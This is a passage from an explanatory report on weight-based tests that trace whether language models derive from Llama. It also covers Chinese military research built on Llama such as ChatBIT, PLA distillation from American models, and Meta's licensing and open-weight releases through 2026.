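r = 1 − 6 Σ (i − m(i))² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of units and m(i) is the position of unit i's partner. If every unit pairs with its counterpart, r is 1. For unrelated models the pairing is a random shuffle, and with 11,008 units r will rarely be more than 0.02 away from zero. The test converts r into a p-value, the probability of getting so close a match by chance, and combines the p-values from all 32 layers.

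The Stanford group tried this on 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, which make 210 pairs. In 69 pairs the models shared an ancestor, and the test identified all 69. These are some of the results for Llama 2 7B:

| Compared with | Origin | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | Trained separately by Meta | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.1 | Fine-tuned from Llama 1 | 0.16 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | Trained separately | 0.36 |
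| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Fine-tuned from Llama 2 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | Llama 2, then 750 billion more tokens | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

Even Meta's own Llama 1 and Llama 2 count as independent under the test, because Meta started training Llama 2 from new random weights. Training on the same text does not produce a false match either. The test found no relation between two models that the group trained with the same design and data but different random starting weights.

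Comparing models' outputs is much less reliable. Meta made Code Llama from Llama 2, but Code Llama's predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of the unrelated Llama 1 did. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) also warns that models with separate origins can give nearly identical answers to many prompts.

A developer could hide a model's ancestry from the simple test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version for SwiGLU models. It pairs the units once by their gate values and once by the values the gate multiplies, then checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling moves both sets of values together, so it doesn't defeat this test. The second version still detected a fine-tuned Llama after the group replaced any one of its feedforward steps with a newly trained one.

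Tests that compare models' weights treat a model trained from scratch as independent, even if it copies every detail of Llama's architecture or learns from another model's outputs. They can, however, recognise inherited weights in a model that was further trained on someone else's outputs. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared one of DeepSeek's Qwen-based R1 distillations with a related Qwen model. The similarity was 0.98 out of 1, while no unrelated pair scored above 0.23.

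In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) ran a similar test, comparing Llama 2 7B with three known derivatives and seven models that other developers had trained separately. The seven included three Chinese models: Yi, Baichuan and InternLM. The method correctly classified all ten as either derived from Llama 2 7B or separately trained. It works only on models with the same number of layers and the same width, so the Yi model must have been the 6-billion-parameter one.

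Yi-34B has a width of 7,168, which means it represents each token as 7,168 numbers. The Llama models available at the time had widths of 4,096, 5,120, 6,656 or 8,192, so their weights would not have fitted into Yi-34B without substantial changes. Yi-34B's scores during training also look like those of a model trained from scratch. In *The Fine Line*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested saved copies of it on MMLU, where guessing scores about 25%. It scored 27.9% after 47 billion tokens, 24.7% after 102 billion and 71.5% after 3 trillion. A model that started from Llama's weights should have scored far higher in the early tests. The early copies presumably came from 01.AI, so this evidence is not fully independent. Together with the mismatched widths, though, it makes 01.AI's account very likely true.

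### Chinese open-weight models in December 2026

The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared them with closed models on an index that combines many benchmarks. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 337. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and an earlier Claude had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The gaps are measured against models the public can use, and the closed laboratories may have had better ones in private.

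A Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, also ranks first among open-weight models in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Meta used to hold this position. When it released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, the model was 71 days behind the closed leaders by Raschka's method, about as close as Kimi K3.1 Pro was at release. In October, Lambert showed a Harvard class a timeline of key open-weight models in *Open Language Models* (2026). The timeline includes no Llama model later than 3.1 405B, and nine of the ten models it lists since the start of 2025 are Chinese.

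Kimi's lead on benchmarks does not show whether Moonshot drew on Llama. Moonshot seems unlikely to have reused Llama's weights. Kimi K2, an earlier model in the series, has about a trillion weights, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Moonshot based K2's design on DeepSeek's V3, which uses only a small part of its weights for each token, whereas the first three generations of Llama use all of them. Kimi K2 does share SwiGLU, rotary embeddings and pre-normalisation with Llama, but by 2025 Moonshot could have taken all three from DeepSeek.

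## ChatBIT, other military research and Meta's answer

Six Chinese researchers fine-tuned Llama to make ChatBIT, a question-answering model for military intelligence. Their paper appeared in the Chinese journal *National Defense Technology* in June 2024. Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, reported on it on 1 November. The team started from Meta's weights, whereas 01.AI had borrowed only Llama's design. Meta had banned military use of the weights since the first release.

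### How the researchers built and tested it

ChatBIT presumably takes its name from the initials of the Beijing Institute of Technology, where three of the six authors worked. The institute is a civilian university with a long history of defence research. One author worked at Minzu University, and the other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body.

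The team wanted a model for open-source intelligence, which draws on public material such as news reports and websites. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, wrote that existing language models made things up too often to be used directly for this work. They collected about 100,000 military dialogue records from the internet and fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama on them. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, cites their paper when describing LoRA, so the team may well have used that cheaper method. The computing probably cost hundreds of dollars, as it had for Vicuna.

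The researchers then gave ChatBIT and Vicuna-13B questions on military subjects. ChatBIT did better on all four of their measures: BLEU, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. All four measure how far the wording of an answer overlaps with that of a reference answer. ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer, ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order. BLEU works from the answer's side:

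BLEU = BP × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

where pₙ is the share of the answer's n-word runs that also occur in the reference, and BP is a penalty for answers shorter than the reference.

None of these measures tests whether an answer is true. If the reference is "The laboratory is in Maryland", the false answer "The laboratory is in Virginia" scores 0.8 on ROUGE-1 and 0.67 on BLEU. The true answer "Its headquarters are in Maryland" scores 0.4 on ROUGE-1, and zero on BLEU because it shares no run of three words with the reference. The team had set out to solve the problem of models making things up, but ChatBIT's higher scores don't show that it did this less often than Vicuna.

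Vicuna was also a weak comparison, because it was a general chatbot with no special training on military subjects. Some of ChatBIT's advantage may be real, since the Berkeley study of imitation models found that a few thousand examples could improve a Llama a lot on one narrow task. Cheung relays two examples from the paper that also suggest a real advantage, though the developers chose both. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described the lab's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got the answer wrong. ChatBIT also explained a Chinese measure of weapons' contribution to combat power in more depth than Vicuna did.

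### Doubtful claims about ChatBIT

The team almost certainly used Llama 1 as its base model, though accounts differ. One version of Pomfret and Pang's Reuters report, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, names Llama 2 13B and dates its release to February 2023, but Meta released Llama 1 that month and Llama 2 in July. Another version, which OODA Loop reproduces under the same title, has "an earlier Llama 13B". Cheung also names Llama 2, but cites the Llama 1 paper and says the model was trained on one trillion tokens. That is the figure for Llama 1 13B, while Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion. Zhang and colleagues write "LLaMA-13B", with the capitals that Meta used for the first version and dropped for the second.

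Nobody has established where the team got its copy of Llama, so it may not have come from the leaked files. By 2024 a project like ChatBIT did not need the leak, because Llama 2 13B was available from Meta.

The coverage used an unreliable figure to compare models with GPT-4. Pomfret and Pang reported that ChatBIT outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4, and Cheung attributed a similar figure to Vicuna. The figure comes from Vicuna's launch test, in which GPT-4 judged the answers but was not one of the models being compared. Beating Vicuna on word overlap doesn't show how ChatBIT would compare with GPT-4.

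There is also no evidence that ChatBIT entered service. The paper listed strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as uses to explore "in the future", and Pomfret and Pang noted that it did not specify whether the model had been put into use. A post by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, nevertheless said the PLA had "deployed" a Llama-derived model.

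### Other military and police research

Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned aircraft maker, also used Llama 2 in simulations of electronic warfare, in which an aircraft protects itself by jamming enemy radar. According to Cheung, Llama chose the overall jamming settings, and smaller programs trained by trial and error adjusted the tactics from moment to moment. Adding Llama raised the reward score, the number of points the simulator gives for good outcomes, by about 25 to 31 percent. That gain depends on how the researchers set up the scoring and may not carry over to real radar.

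Researchers at an institute of NORINCO, a state-owned arms manufacturer, explored using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to direct computer-generated forces, the simulated troops and vehicles in military exercises. Other papers proposed using Llama for police work, such as summarising incident reports and sorting them by urgency. According to Cheung, such techniques were being studied in places including Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province.

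The PLA's patent applications also mention Llama, often among several other models. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report for the security company Recorded Future, describes an October 2024 application in which the National University of Defense Technology proposed processing satellite imagery with Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B. In December, Geng Guotong, one of ChatBIT's two military authors, applied for a patent on a system that writes Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. The application refers to Llama, BLOOM (also a foreign model) and three Chinese model families. A NORINCO institute based its own military intelligence system on a Chinese model, ChatGLM. Patent applications describe designs that the applicants may never have built, and Haver concluded that it remained unclear how extensively the PLA would use generative AI for intelligence.

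### Meta's answer and the argument over the licence

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) quotes in full a further statement, in which Meta called the alleged role of a "single, and outdated" version of an American model irrelevant. Meta said that China was already investing more than $1 trillion to overtake the United States in technology, and that Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American ones.

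Meta could fairly call Llama 1 "outdated", since it was twenty months old and Meta had since released a model with 405 billion parameters. But it wasn't fair to refer to a "single" version, because the Reuters report that Meta was answering also described AVIC's work with Llama 2.

Cheung argued that Meta's restrictions were "paper tigers" that had not stopped PLA researchers, and that Meta had no means of holding those researchers to account. This is hard to dispute, since Meta can't inspect a Chinese military institute's computers and an American court could not easily compel the institute to comply. Neither China's defence ministry nor the researchers replied to Reuters. William Hannas, lead analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), saw no way of keeping China out of the "cookie jar".

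The sceptics have the better case on whether ChatBIT matters, but one of their comparisons is misleading. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 dialogue records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens that go into most models. Pineau had an obvious interest in playing the project down. Llama had already been pretrained on data at that scale, and the team got the pretrained model from Meta for free. For fine-tuning, 100,000 records is a normal amount, about twice as many as Stanford used for Alpaca.

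Kyle Miller, a research analyst at CSET, made a stronger objection. Mobile World Live reported that Miller described ChatBIT as a simple question-and-answer bot and saw nothing in the paper to suggest the bot would be very useful to a military, especially when newer Chinese models were better than Llama 13B. Published scores support the point about newer models. 01.AI's Yi-34B, released seven months before the ChatBIT paper appeared, scored higher on the MMLU exam than the largest Llama 1. Cheung wrote that adaptations of Llama "are improving" China's defence capabilities, but the evidence consists of papers, simulations and a test against Vicuna.

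The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024) accepts that the Llama model behind ChatBIT was weak and that Chinese developers had largely caught up with models of GPT-4's generation. It warns instead about Meta's plan to keep releasing stronger models. The paper argues that the American lead should grow, because each new generation needs far more computing power and US export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips. It adds that the next generation may give real help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If Meta published the weights of such a model, China would get it immediately, without needing the chips to train it.

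The forecast in the first half of this argument has not held up well. The best Chinese open-weight model now trails the best public closed one by only about three months. The second half applies whenever an American company has a model well ahead of anything in China and considers publishing it, even if the forecast is wrong about some other models.

Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited the Llama reports as a reason to pass the ENFORCE Act, a bill to authorise export controls on AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation supported such controls and wrote that Meta was lobbying against the bill.

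### Meta opens Llama to the US military

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US government agencies and defence contractors. Its partners included Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The Decoder's *Meta touts its "American open-source AI models" as key to out-AI China* lists some of the first projects. Oracle was building a system to search aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could make repairs faster, and Scale AI was adapting Llama to plan missions and find weaknesses in an adversary's defences.

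Meyer doubted that Meta was reacting to the ChatBIT story, because it could hardly have assembled so many partners in a few days. He also pointed out that the American contractors would be doing roughly what the Chinese researchers had done, but with Meta's permission.

Meta did this by granting exceptions to the ban, which stayed in the acceptable use policy. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta still invites government agencies and their partners to contact the company if the policy prohibits what they want to do with Llama. The PLA's researchers had used Llama without an exception, so the ban had mainly restrained companies that Meta could sue, such as Lockheed Martin, which needed one.

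Nick Clegg, Meta's head of policy, presented the decision as part of a contest with China over whose open models the rest of the world would build on. The argument was awkward that week because any model open enough to become a global standard would also be open to the PLA.

### The PLA turns to DeepSeek and to distillation

By 2025 Chinese military buyers were asking for Chinese models. A Reuters review of procurement records, carried by the Taipei Times, found a dozen PLA tenders from that year indicating the use of DeepSeek and one referring to Alibaba's Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) counted dozens of procurement documents in six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools. That is a small number for a portal that posts around 25,000 notices a day, and a tender doesn't show whether a supplier delivered what the buyer wanted.

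According to Haver, one contractor said it had supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek model for open-source intelligence, which was also ChatBIT's intended use. PLA writers value DeepSeek partly because it runs on Chinese chips and reduces dependence on Western technology, a goal Chinese officials call "algorithmic sovereignty". Some of the PLA's DeepSeek systems may still contain Meta's weights, because two of the smaller R1 models that DeepSeek released are fine-tuned Llamas.

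Claims about these systems need as much caution as those about ChatBIT. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. To do that, planners would have to finish a scenario every 17 seconds without a break, so the comparison can't be with careful human work. Opinion inside the PLA is also divided. Cheung and Lau cite military researchers who found that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively, and others who worried about data leaks.

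Military researchers have also used American models whose weights they cannot download. Aaj TV's *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation. In one, researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write summaries of software code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries, because they considered outside models unsuitable for classified information and wanted one that could run entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training examples for a program that classifies social media posts.

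Some of the 80 documents don't involve copying from American companies, because distillation is also an ordinary way to shrink a model. One example is a Chinese military university's project to fit an image-processing model onto drones. The two American models named are small or old. But keeping a model's weights secret doesn't prevent distillation, as Alpaca had already shown.

A company that runs its own model can at least try to interfere. Anthropic told Reuters that it doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China and monitors use for violations. Distillation also transfers only selected skills from the teacher model to the student, while a copy of the weights includes everything the model can do.

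### Meta's releases in 2026

Meta changed its policy on open weights twice in 2026. In April it introduced Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, but did not release the weights. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter covered this break with the Llama years in *Life After Llama*. On 10 August Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, and Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Zuckerberg argued the United States should respond to Chinese open models by making better ones, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.

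Meta released Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows use for any purpose, including military use. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* notes that Glimmer drops Llama's user threshold and acceptable use policy. *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) reports that Amanda Brock, chief executive of the industry body OpenUK, called it a true open source licence without commercial restrictions. If the Academy of Military Science fine-tuned Glimmer, Meta could no longer call the use unauthorised under its licence.

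The larger model, Muse Spark Open, followed on 15 October. It has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion of them for each token, and can run on two high-end desktop computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes additional safety training and testing against the most severe risks. The weights come under a new Muse Model License with "limited commercial terms". The announcement does not mention military use, so it does not settle whether Meta has brought back the ban it dropped for Glimmer.

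Meta still keeps its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed. It launched the model shortly before Muse Spark Open, and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company withheld the weights for security and performance reasons, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).
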